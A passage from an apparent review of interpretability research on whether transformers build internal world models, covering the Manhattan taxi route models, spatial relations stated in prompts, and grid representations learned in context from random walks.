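The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity determines the rest. A model given only two positions has too little history to trace the curve, so it needs the acceleration, which for a single planet is proportional to the force. With a longer history, it doesn't need the acceleration. The models given more of the past also predicted the orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse over the law of gravity.

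## The Manhattan taxi models

Two research groups examined the same network, a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, and reached opposite conclusions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged it "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside it and found what they call a highly faithful map. Both groups agree that the model sometimes generates routes along streets that do not exist. They disagree about whether these errors come from an incorrect map or from losing track of the current position on a correct one.

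### Routes as training data

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then a list of moves such as "N NW NE E", and finally a marker for the end of the ride. There are eight possible directions, but typically only two are legal at an intersection. The sequences contain no coordinates or street lengths, and they never name the intersections along the way, so a model has to infer the taxi's location from the moves.

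The researchers built three training sets and trained a separate model on each. The first contains 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after adding random delays to the streets. The third contains 91 million random walks, in which the destination is wherever the walk ends. The dispute concerns the random-walk model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

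The "true street map" in this study is a transition graph, so a model could produce perfect routes without encoding the length of any street. It could therefore pass the tests without having a coordinate map, but failing them would be evidence that it lacks even the simpler graph.

### Looking beyond the next move

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. For new pairs of intersections, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

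Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect 4 to show why legal moves can be misleading evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Very different boards allow the same next move, so distinguishing them takes a sequence of moves long enough to fill a column on one board but not on the other.

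The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, extends this point to any system with a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and no redundant states. For any two states in such a system, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, but the sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the models on whole continuations.

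Their *sequence compression* test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. If even one move fell below that threshold, the model failed on that pair.

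*Sequence distinction* uses pairs of routes that lead to different states. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that actually distinguish the two states, and recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that are also among the model's.

| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
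| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it allows different continuations after two routes to the same state. When the researchers compared continuations of only one move, its compression score was 100%, so the problem appears only in longer continuations.

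The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. The random-walk model looks considerably better with a threshold of 0.01%, scoring 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall. With 10%, compression fell to 0.16. No threshold gave a perfect result, but the test can be passed, since a transformer trained on random games of Othello scored 0.98 on compression.

### A map drawn from the model's routes

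Vafa and colleagues also generated 6,400 routes from each model and drew the streets those routes would require. Their algorithm puts every intersection in its true location and uses real streets wherever they fit. When a route contains an illegal move, the algorithm adds a made-up street in that direction. It chooses the endpoint (within half a mile, in the main version) that keeps the rest of the route legal for as long as possible.

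In the resulting map of the random-walk model, some streets point in impossible directions and others would need flyovers. To check whether a few random mistakes could explain this, the researchers relabeled random moves in correct routes, at a rate matched to the model's errors. The map drawn from these corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan.

This control rules out random errors in writing down a correct route, but a model's errors may not be random. If the model's estimate of the taxi's position were off by a few blocks, its next several moves would make sense from the wrong intersection, and the algorithm would have to add a long street to fit them.

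In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with other legal ones, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of moves at random, the shortest-path model completed 69% of its rides, down from 99%. The random-walk model still completed 97% when they replaced half the moves, and 74% when they replaced three-quarters. With three-quarters replaced, completion fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

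Public accounts did not always distinguish between the models. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. That figure fits the shortest-path model. The random-walk model, which produced the tangled map in the paper's main illustration, lost no accuracy when 1% of streets were closed.

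### Moving the taxi inside the model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the overall average:

feature of intersection *v* = average activation at *v* − average activation everywhere

The decoding method picks the intersection whose average activation is closest to the current activation. At layer 18, it was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the held-out rides. The earlier probe had already recovered position almost as well, so decoding alone does not settle the dispute. The features are more useful for editing the taxi's position than for decoding it.

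For example, suppose intersection X is one block south of the destination and intersection T is one block west of it. A taxi at X should go north, and a taxi at T should go east. When the taxi arrived at X, the researchers subtracted X's feature from the activation at layer 11 and added T's, each multiplied by 1.5. The edit counted as a success if the model's top prediction changed to east, the move that leads from T to the destination.

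The researchers tried this edit in 24,877 scenes. For 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections, it succeeded in more than half the scenes. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. In a sample of 200 scenes, the success rate was 93% with the edit, 8% when the researchers used the features of random intersections, and 0% with no edit.

This test is close to the one proposed for the hypothetical town, where an edit moves the walker from the church to the market. It is good evidence that the model uses its encoded position to choose a move. But the taxi is always one move from its destination, so the test does not cover longer routes. The edits also move the taxi only between real intersections, so the model could succeed without coordinates.

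### Recovering the streets

The intersection features also specify the legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues passed each intersection's average activation at layer 31 to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. With a 1% threshold, this gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. However, a model could encode that a northward move is legal without encoding where it leads, so they ran two further tests.

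The steering test used an artificial prompt built from averaged activations, with the feature of one intersection added. After the model received a legal move, the intersection feature that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 street segments. The correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3%.

The probing test used a separate linear probe for each of the eight directions. The probe for north, for example, takes an activation from an ordinary ride and predicts the feature of the next intersection to the north. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes found the correct neighbour 89.2% of the time, including for moves the taxi did not make. With shuffled targets, they succeeded 0.03% of the time.

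The steering result is harder to dismiss, because the model's own layers produce the next intersection. The researchers fitted the probes to the true street map, but this can't have given the probes information about streets at intersections left out of the fitting. One rule for "north" can work at new intersections only if the activations already contain information about the neighbours or have a regular structure across the city. The wave patterns from the earlier theory of word counts have this kind of structure, since moving along a wave by a fixed distance is a linear operation. Beckmann and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

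### Keeping track of position and heading for the goal

The grid walkers in the earlier experiments computed their position by averaging all their moves. This would not work in Manhattan, where a move north can cover very different distances. The taxi model relies instead on its recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from all earlier tokens in rides of about 30 moves, decoding accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the six most recent positions in place, accuracy was 91.7%. Removing the features of the past moves instead had almost no effect.

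The model therefore seems to update its position one street at a time, which is how one would follow a transition graph.

The model also encodes the direction to the destination. The researchers call this signal a goal compass and found it in a two-dimensional plane of the activations, where the angle corresponds to the bearing from the current intersection. The median error was 18.1 degrees, which is reasonably precise for choosing among eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart.

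To test whether the model uses the compass, the researchers set it to a chosen bearing at every step. After 12 moves, the taxi's direction of travel differed from that bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane instead made no difference.

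The compass is a kind of relative-position encoding that gives the bearing to the goal but not the distance. It can help predict even a random walk, because the destination is in the prompt and the walk has to end there. Moves towards the destination are therefore somewhat more likely, as they were on the grid.

### How overlapping features cause illegal moves

If the model represents the streets correctly, something else must explain its illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has independent directions. The 4,516 intersection features mostly lie within 244 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees.

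Because of this overlap, activating one feature partly activates others. The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67, so if the feature for the taxi's true position has a strength of 400, its neighbour will read about 268 even without noise, a gap of 132. If the strength drops to 200, the gap shrinks to 66. The same amount of noise is then more likely to make the wrong intersection's feature read higher, and the model may output a move that is legal only from that intersection.

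The position signal is weakest in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically start 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs used for the reconstructed map are typically 32 moves apart. In those longer rides, the taxi is sometimes still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 moves. Rides in which this happens make up 0.1% of held-out rides like those in training and 5.4% of the longer rides, but 57.4% of the rides that end in an illegal move.

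Several interventions support this account. When the researchers weakened the position signal and added noise in rides that were going well, the model started to make illegal moves. When they cleared the noise in rides that were about to fail, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. When they pushed the model towards a particular wrong intersection, its top prediction at the strongest setting was illegal in 48% of cases, and every one of those moves would have been legal at that intersection. False streets in the model would not explain this pattern.

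Changing only the destination to a more distant one usually weakens the position signal. The account does not explain this, and Beckmann and colleagues do not know why the model learned to do it.

### Reconsidering the failed tests

The compression test was meant to detect whether the model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed. Both routes in every pair decoded to the correct intersection, and the failures appeared only in the model's continuations of the routes.

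A test that kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination confirmed this. The model scored 0.983 with destinations up to four moves away, but 0.167 with destinations more than 60 moves away. Continuations to the distant destinations were about 85 moves long, so a pair passed only if all of the roughly 2,550 moves in its 30 continuations cleared the threshold. If each move had an independent 99.9% chance of clearing it, only about 8% of pairs would pass. A low score can therefore come from rare errors that add up over long rides.

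The detour test has a similar problem. Single forced moves did not weaken the position signal, but repeatedly forcing the least likely move kept the taxi far from its goal for a long time and produced very unusual routes.

In the most direct test of their account, the researchers added the feature of the true intersection after every move. This gives the model the taxi's location but no other information about the streets. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Successful detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

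The edit eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the shortfall in compression. Stronger or better-placed edits might eliminate more. The experiment shows that localisation errors cause many of the failures, but not that they cause all of them.

Both verdicts can be partly right because they rest on different definitions. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by behaviour, so a model recovers the map if it can generate every legal route and no illegal ones. The model still fails by that standard. But the tangled drawing does not show which streets the model has learned, because a model that has an accurate map but loses track of its position can produce the same drawing.

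Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the reanalysis. In an earlier online thread, Vafa (2025) wrote that the 2024 tests "studied single tasks" and that behaviour on new tasks is a better measure. According to notes on one of Vafa's talks, *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, a complete account of a model's internal mechanisms would make its world model easy to evaluate, but obtaining one may not be feasible.

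### Grouping intersections by their allowed moves

Two intersections tend to have similar features if the same moves are legal at both, even if they are far apart. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the feature is closer to the average feature for that intersection's set than to the average for any other set. Beckmann and colleagues also clustered the features, and the clusters matched the sets of legal moves much better than they matched areas of the city.

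*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which also covers planetary orbits, gives this kind of grouping as one reason why models have poor world models. The criticism would be correct for a model that encoded only the legal moves. Such a model would treat hundreds of intersections as the same place and could not work out what comes after the next move.

The taxi model's features are similar within each group but not identical. They still identify almost every intersection and lead to the right neighbours. A transition graph requires only that each node be distinguishable and connect to the right others, regardless of which nodes have similar vectors.

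The grouping can even help. If the model briefly confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move will still be legal, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. Beckmann and colleagues found that most mistakes were harmless in this way.

They also followed a smaller random-walk model through training. After 3,000 of 300,000 training steps, its features gave the full set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections passed the 90% decoding test. The share that passed later rose to 99.6%, while the grouping became slightly looser. The model apparently learned to distinguish types of intersection before it learned to identify the taxi's specific intersection.

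### Different routes and a different objective

Beckmann and colleagues compared five models using the same methods. In the table, "decoded" is the share of intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy, and "edit works" is the share for which the position edit succeeds in most scenes. The compass error measures how far the taxi's direction deviates from the one the researchers impose. The last two columns give the share of rides without an illegal move and the share of detours completed.

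| Training | Decoded | Edit works | Streets by probing | Compass error | Legal rides | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
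| Random walks, small model, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The original verdict holds up much better for the two shortest-path models, which have a usable compass but a poor map. The amount of training does not explain this, because the noisy shortest-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens and the large random-walk model only 4.7 billion. Random walks take the taxi along streets that no efficient route would use, while efficient routes can mostly follow the direction to the goal, as in the route-finding models on the small grid.

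The shortest-path model also contains information that a probe can read but the model hardly uses. In a separate experiment, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged features. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for edits with the averaged features.

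The model in the last row comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their method adds a second objective to training. Let *h*ₜ be the model's final activation at step *t*, and *x*ₜ₊₁ the next token. A small extra network *f* has to predict the next activation from these two alone. In simplified form, training minimises

error in predicting *x*ₜ₊₁ + λ · distance between *f*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁) and *h*ₜ₊₁

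where λ sets the weight of the new term. An ordinary transformer can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so it has little reason to gather everything relevant into one activation. The extra network has no access to earlier tokens. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, *h*ₜ must be a sufficient statistic, like position and time for the grid walkers.

For a taxi, the current intersection and the next move determine the next intersection, so this objective directly rewards a model for encoding where streets lead. The probing score for streets rises from 81.9% to 94.8%, as expected, while most other scores barely change. In the steering test, however, the next-latent model does worse than the small model with ordinary training, with the correct next intersection among the top five for only 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect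 that the artificial prompt suits these models badly and trust the probes more. For the small models, the evidence that they encode streets therefore comes mainly from decoding.

Teoh and colleagues reported larger gains in behaviour. Compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and success with random detours rose from 85% to 95%. However, a model trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95%. Beckmann and colleagues found a gain of only 0.03 in compression when they reran the original code, and only one percentage point on the harder detours.

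The small models navigate better than the large one, but they made six passes through the data and the large model made only one. Teoh and colleagues found that one pass was not enough for performance to level off. Some of the original model's failures may therefore be due to unfinished training.

### A street graph and a bearing

The interventions on the random-walk model support the view that it uses a transition graph and a bearing to the goal. Its features also encode Manhattan's layout accurately enough for a linear probe to recover the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this layout.

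The same probe scores 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on an untrained network, so it explains about half the variance before the network has learned anything. This is probably because each feature is an average over many rides. Rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, so even a random network produces similar averages for them. Learning the transition graph could account for much of the remaining variance, since models can form a layout just by memorising a graph's links.

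The raw geometry is also unlike a map. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the closest pairs in the city have an average cosine similarity of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the most distant pairs. Legal moves affect the similarity between features much more than distance does.

The compass is the best hint that the model uses the layout. A model with coordinates for both the taxi and the goal could subtract them to find the bearing. But it could also have learned bearings piecemeal from the training walks, which contain billions of steps that each pair a current intersection with a destination. The shortest-path models have a fairly good compass despite their poor maps, so a rough idea of the area may be enough. To test whether the model computes the bearing from coordinates, one could change only the part of an intersection's feature that the coordinate probe reads. If it does,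 shifting the taxi's encoded longitude should turn the compass by a predictable angle.

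## Spatial relations stated in a prompt

The taxi model learned a single city during training. A language model can also be given a new layout in a prompt, such as "The library is east of the museum, and the museum is east of the station." The model's weights don't change while it reads, so any representation it builds of this layout has to be in its activations. It could place all three buildings along an internal axis as it reads, or it could store the two statements and combine them only when someone asks about the library and the station.

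### Splicing two prompts together

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested these two possibilities on 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt states two relations among three things and then asks about a relation that may follow from them. Only three of the 14 settings are spatial.

| Kind of relation | Settings |
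|---|---|
| Spatial order | east–west, north–south, ahead–behind |
| Other orderings | company rank, age, height, speed, exact age difference |
| Family | mothers and daughters, ancestors and descendants |
| Signed interactions | genes that activate or repress each other, neurons that excite or inhibit each other |
| Equivalence | logical propositions, variables |

The spatial prompts put three places on a line and give no distances. None of them describes a two-dimensional layout.

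Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer the questions, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. To find out how, the researchers spliced together activations recorded from two different prompts and had the model answer questions from the result. Because this method relies on the model's own answers rather than a probe, any information it finds is information the model can use.

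In one experiment, the first prompt makes Beth the daughter of Alice and the mother of Carol, and the second makes Eve the daughter of Daisy and the mother of Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations at Beth's first mention in the first prompt with Eve's from the second. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. If Eve's activations carried the fact that her mother is Daisy, the model should still have named Daisy as her mother.

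The activations at a name therefore seem to combine the name with a slot in the structure. In most settings, Qin and colleagues could make two people trade places by adding the difference between their slots to one person's activations and subtracting it from the other's. They give the three spatial settings as examples of exceptions. They suspect that the words after each name carry a second copy of the information, which the edit leaves unchanged.

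### Stored links or assigned positions

The next experiment tests whether a slot is a position. The two prompts use the same names and differ only in the first relation.

| Prompt | First relation | Second relation | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | granddaughter |
| Donor | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | sister |

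The researchers kept the control's activations but replaced those for the words "has daughter Carol" with the donor's. If the model places people as it reads, the transplanted activations contain Carol's position in the donor's family, level with Alice, and the model should call her Alice's sister. If the model stores links instead, they contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts. The model should then combine that link with the control's first link and call Carol Alice's granddaughter.

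The answers generally matched the stored links across models and settings. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models mainly keep pairwise relations (a constraint encoding) and combine them when a question requires it, rather than placing everything in a global coordinate system in advance.

The evidence is weaker for the three spatial settings than for some other settings. Suppose the control puts the library east of the museum and the museum east of the station, and the donor reverses the first relation. In the donor, the library could be east or west of the station, so the position hypothesis predicts the answer "Unknown". But Qin and colleagues note that the models do not reliably answer "Unknown" when they should, so a guess could match the answer that stored links predict.

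The setting with exact age differences avoids this problem. If Alice is a year older than Beth and Beth is a year older than Carol, reversing the first relation makes Alice and Carol the same age. These prompts amount to a number line with known distances, and Qin and colleagues report similar results for them. Those results are probably the study's best evidence against coordinates, though they concern ages, not places.

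The family trees gave some contrary results. When the researchers swapped the two prompts, they took Carol's activations from the prompt that makes her Alice's granddaughter and put them into the prompt that makes Beth Alice's mother. Gemma-3-27B's answers to some questions about Alice and Carol then followed the transplanted activations, but its answer to another followed the prompt that received them. The model also had trouble with whether Beth is Carol's mother, although this is stated in both prompts.

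Stored links do not readily explain that last result, but positions would. Counted in generations down from Alice, the transplanted Carol is at 2 and Beth is at −1, so they are three generations apart and Beth can't be Carol's mother. Plots of the activations in Llama-3.1-70B also suggest a mixture. At the second relation word, the activations depended on both relations, while at Carol's name they depended mostly on the last one. Qin and colleagues think both kinds of information may be present, but do not know why a model relies on one or the other.

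A chain of three landmarks also leaves only one pair to infer, so working out positions helps a model little. Placing every landmark once would help far more if there were twenty.

### Directions that add up

A year earlier, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They define a spatial world model as a three-dimensional space, a set of objects and a position for each object. From this they derive two requirements. Opposite relations should point in opposite directions, with independent ones at right angles, and combined relations should be sums:

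*r*(right) = −*r*(left)

*r*(above-left) ≈ *r*(above) + *r*(left)

Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B, and its inputs were sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The sentences use 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. These relations cover more of space than Qin's chains do, but they don't include distances.

Probes identified the relation stated in a sentence with 100% accuracy at three layers, using the activation just before the full stop. This requires very little of the model, which only has to retain the relation word from the sentence.

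In the full activations at layer 24, the directions for left and right were within 15 degrees of being exact opposites. Above and below were off by 63 degrees, and in front and behind were off by 84, which made that last pair nearly perpendicular. When the researchers kept only the top three principal components, all three pairs were within about 12 degrees of being opposites.

The test of sums shows the same contrast. Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the average activation for "diagonally above and right". On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the four diagonals in the plane averaged 0.40 in the full activations and 0.99 after the reduction to principal components. Even 0.40 is far above chance for vectors with 3,072 numbers. But the label for each diagonal relation contains both direction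 words, so a model that only encoded which words appeared could pass this test.

The researchers also report that object activations form clusters in the reduced space by whether the object is above, below, left or right. The clusters matched the stated relation for 77.5% of objects. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first object's name cannot depend on a relation that comes later in the sentence. If the first object's cluster reflects that relation, the information must come from a later token, where the relation word is also available. Four clusters are also closer to a group-membership code than to coordinates.

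To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. An edit counted as successful if the answer contained the matching word. Edits always succeeded for above, below and left, but succeeded in only 79% of cases for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would also pass this test. A more informative test would use the edit to move the cup above the table, then ask where the table is relative to the cup.

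The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they combine relations in different ways. Tehenan and colleagues combine two relations between the same two objects, such as above and left, while Qin and colleagues chain relations across three objects. A model could store each relation as a separate link labeled with a direction, and those directions could add together without the model ever working out a layout. Most of Qin and colleagues' results also concern much larger models.

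One could tell a model that the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, then check whether the book's activation points above and to the left of the table. Tehenan and colleagues give a prompt like this as an example of their data, but they report results only for pairs of objects.

### Coordinates written into the prompt

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had models move an agent to a goal on a 5×5 grid, one step at a time. The prompt described the whole grid in one of six formats. Two gave coordinates, two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two used prose. Coordinates worked best. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with its best coordinate format, compared with 30% for the best of the other formats. A 90-billion-parameter model reached 98%.

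If the model converted every format into the same internal map, a probe fitted on one format should work on the others. Martorell fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict which cells contained the agent and the goal. The probes beat chance within each format at every layer, but did much worse on other formats, especially those of a different type. Transfer was better than average in the last layer, but still not significantly better than chance.

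Some individual numbers in the activations, which Martorell calls units, tracked the same feature of the agent's position in all six formats. 448 units tracked its horizontal position, 258 tracked its vertical position, and 373 tracked whether it was at the edge. No unit marked the same cell in every format.

These units could be part of a shared coordinate code or, more simply, they could track the agent's next move. An agent in the leftmost column usually has to go right, so units that track the next move would also correlate with horizontal position, whatever the format.

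The model also didn't need the units that tracked position. When Martorell silenced them, the model reached the goal in 62% of trials, compared with 59% when intact. The model may have other copies of the same information. As with the route-finding models on the small grid, a relative-position encoding would be enough for this task.

### A grid that appears during a random walk

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that never mentions space. The researchers arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4×4 grid and took a random walk across it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the words along the walk, without the direction of each step. The model could not have learned the arrangement in advance.

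Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each word's occurrences among the last 50 tokens. After enough steps, a plot of the first two principal components of these averages showed the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices appeared in the same way. When they arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order of the week stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the next two.

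They measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

where *h*ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model began to predict valid next words much more accurately. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model reorganises its activations to match the graph, and that this is what allows it to do the task.

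### The grid as a by-product

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a well-known mechanism in transformers that repeats word pairs from earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. The circuit uses two types of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation of the next one, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word last time. On a random walk, every word that followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so the prediction is always valid.

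Arditi switched off different sets of heads in the same model and measured how much probability it gave to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

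Without the induction heads, the model kept its grid but did the task badly, so the grid alone is not enough. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy did not rise the way a perfect copier's would, but a real circuit might copy imperfectly.

Arditi suggests that the grid comes from the previous-token heads. Each word's activation picks up a little of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, a word's activation becomes a blend of the word and its neighbours. To see what this does on its own, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector *e*ᵢ and mixed them once:

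new vector for word *i* = *e*ᵢ + average of *e*ⱼ over its neighbours *j*

The random vectors showed no structure, but after this single step the plot showed a clear grid.

This happens for the same reason that word counts produced maps. Random vectors contain every pattern across the grid in roughly equal amounts, and mixing changes those amounts. In a pattern that changes slowly across the grid, each value is close to the average of its neighbours, so adding that average nearly doubles it. In a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the neighbours' average is the negative of each value, so adding it cancels the pattern. The slowest-changing patterns therefore become the largest, and plotting two of them against each other gives the grid.

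A transition graph is enough to create the picture, and the model need not store it as a graph. Arditi acknowledges two gaps in this account. Real attention heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding it. They also work from the start of the text, while the grid appears only after many words.

### Evidence that the model uses the grid

The grid could begin as a by-product and still be useful to the model. In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Jack Ransome removed the three dimensions that contained most of the grid, and the probability on valid words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. With the top 32 previous-token heads switched off, the probability was 28%, and removing the three grid dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry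 is a significant part of how these heads help with the task.

The model evidently uses something in those dimensions, but it may not be the layout. If Arditi is right, they also encode the previous word, which induction heads use for copying. Removing those dimensions would then damage the copying circuit even if the model never compared positions.

Another of Ransome's results counts against a coordinate map. The grid appeared in nearly the same dimensions each time the same words kept the same places, but it moved to almost unrelated dimensions when their places changed. The model's later layers have fixed weights, so they could not have learned to extract "east" from a direction that changes with every prompt. They could still measure how similar two words' representations are, which would be enough to pick out neighbours.

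Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that language models both copy and infer structure. They gave models random walks that mixed two different graphs, and found the layouts of both graphs at once in perpendicular sets of dimensions. They think this is hard to explain by copying alone. Neighbour mixing might also produce this result, since each word would blend with its neighbours from both graphs.

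Their interventions are stronger evidence. Transplanting late-layer activations from one prompt to another carried over almost all of the model's preference for one graph. Pushing the activations along a direction that distinguishes the graphs also shifted the predictions as intended, while control vectors of the same size did not. These edits changed which graph the model followed, but not a word's position on the graph.

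### Using the grid for something else

A model with a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They first reproduced the finding that activations come to reflect the layout.

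The first test changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk began their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. The activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the models used them. One would expect this from a copying circuit that works best when the current word comes immediately before the prediction.

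The second test required the model to use the layout itself. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Words two rows apart never appeared next to each other in the walk, so the model could not find the answer by copying. A model with a coordinate map could do the task easily by adding the displacement, which is the same in every example, to the new word's position.

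The open models did poorly overall. Their best results with this rule were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid, and even that may overstate their ability. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that picked at random from the remaining three would be right 33% of the time.

Lepori and colleagues checked whether working out the rule was the difficulty by stating each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose considerably, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, so they could often work out the rule when given the coordinates. The researchers also found that the words' activations reflected the grid less well inside the examples, where the model needed the layout, than during the walk.

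Models that write out their reasoning did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, so newer models may do better. When the prompt stated the coordinates, the Gemini models scored near the maximum. They could also often identify that a walk came from a grid of a certain size, though not necessarily where each word belonged on it. A model that reasons in writing could in principle write a table of coordinates and use it. Its map would then be partly in the text, not only in its activations.

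### Where the findings really conflict

Park and Arditi give incompatible accounts of what the grid is for, based on the same activations in the same model. Lepori's results favour Arditi's reading, at least for layouts learned from a walk, because the models could hardly use the grid for anything except predicting the next step. The results do not contradict Park's observation that the grid is there.

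Qin's prompts state each relation once and name its direction, whereas a random walk shows each connection many times without naming a direction. The models can combine Qin's stated relations when a question requires it. The grid in Park's plots also appears in averages over many occurrences of a word, while Qin and colleagues changed the activations at particular words. A model could therefore store only links in both cases and still produce a grid in one.

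None of these studies spliced activations from prompts that describe a two-dimensional layout with several routes between the same places. Such a layout would contain many more pairs of places for which stored links and assigned positions predict different results. The finding that models store links is therefore well supported for short chains of relations, but whether it holds for a layout like a town's remains open.

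## Tests that separate a coordinate map from its alternatives

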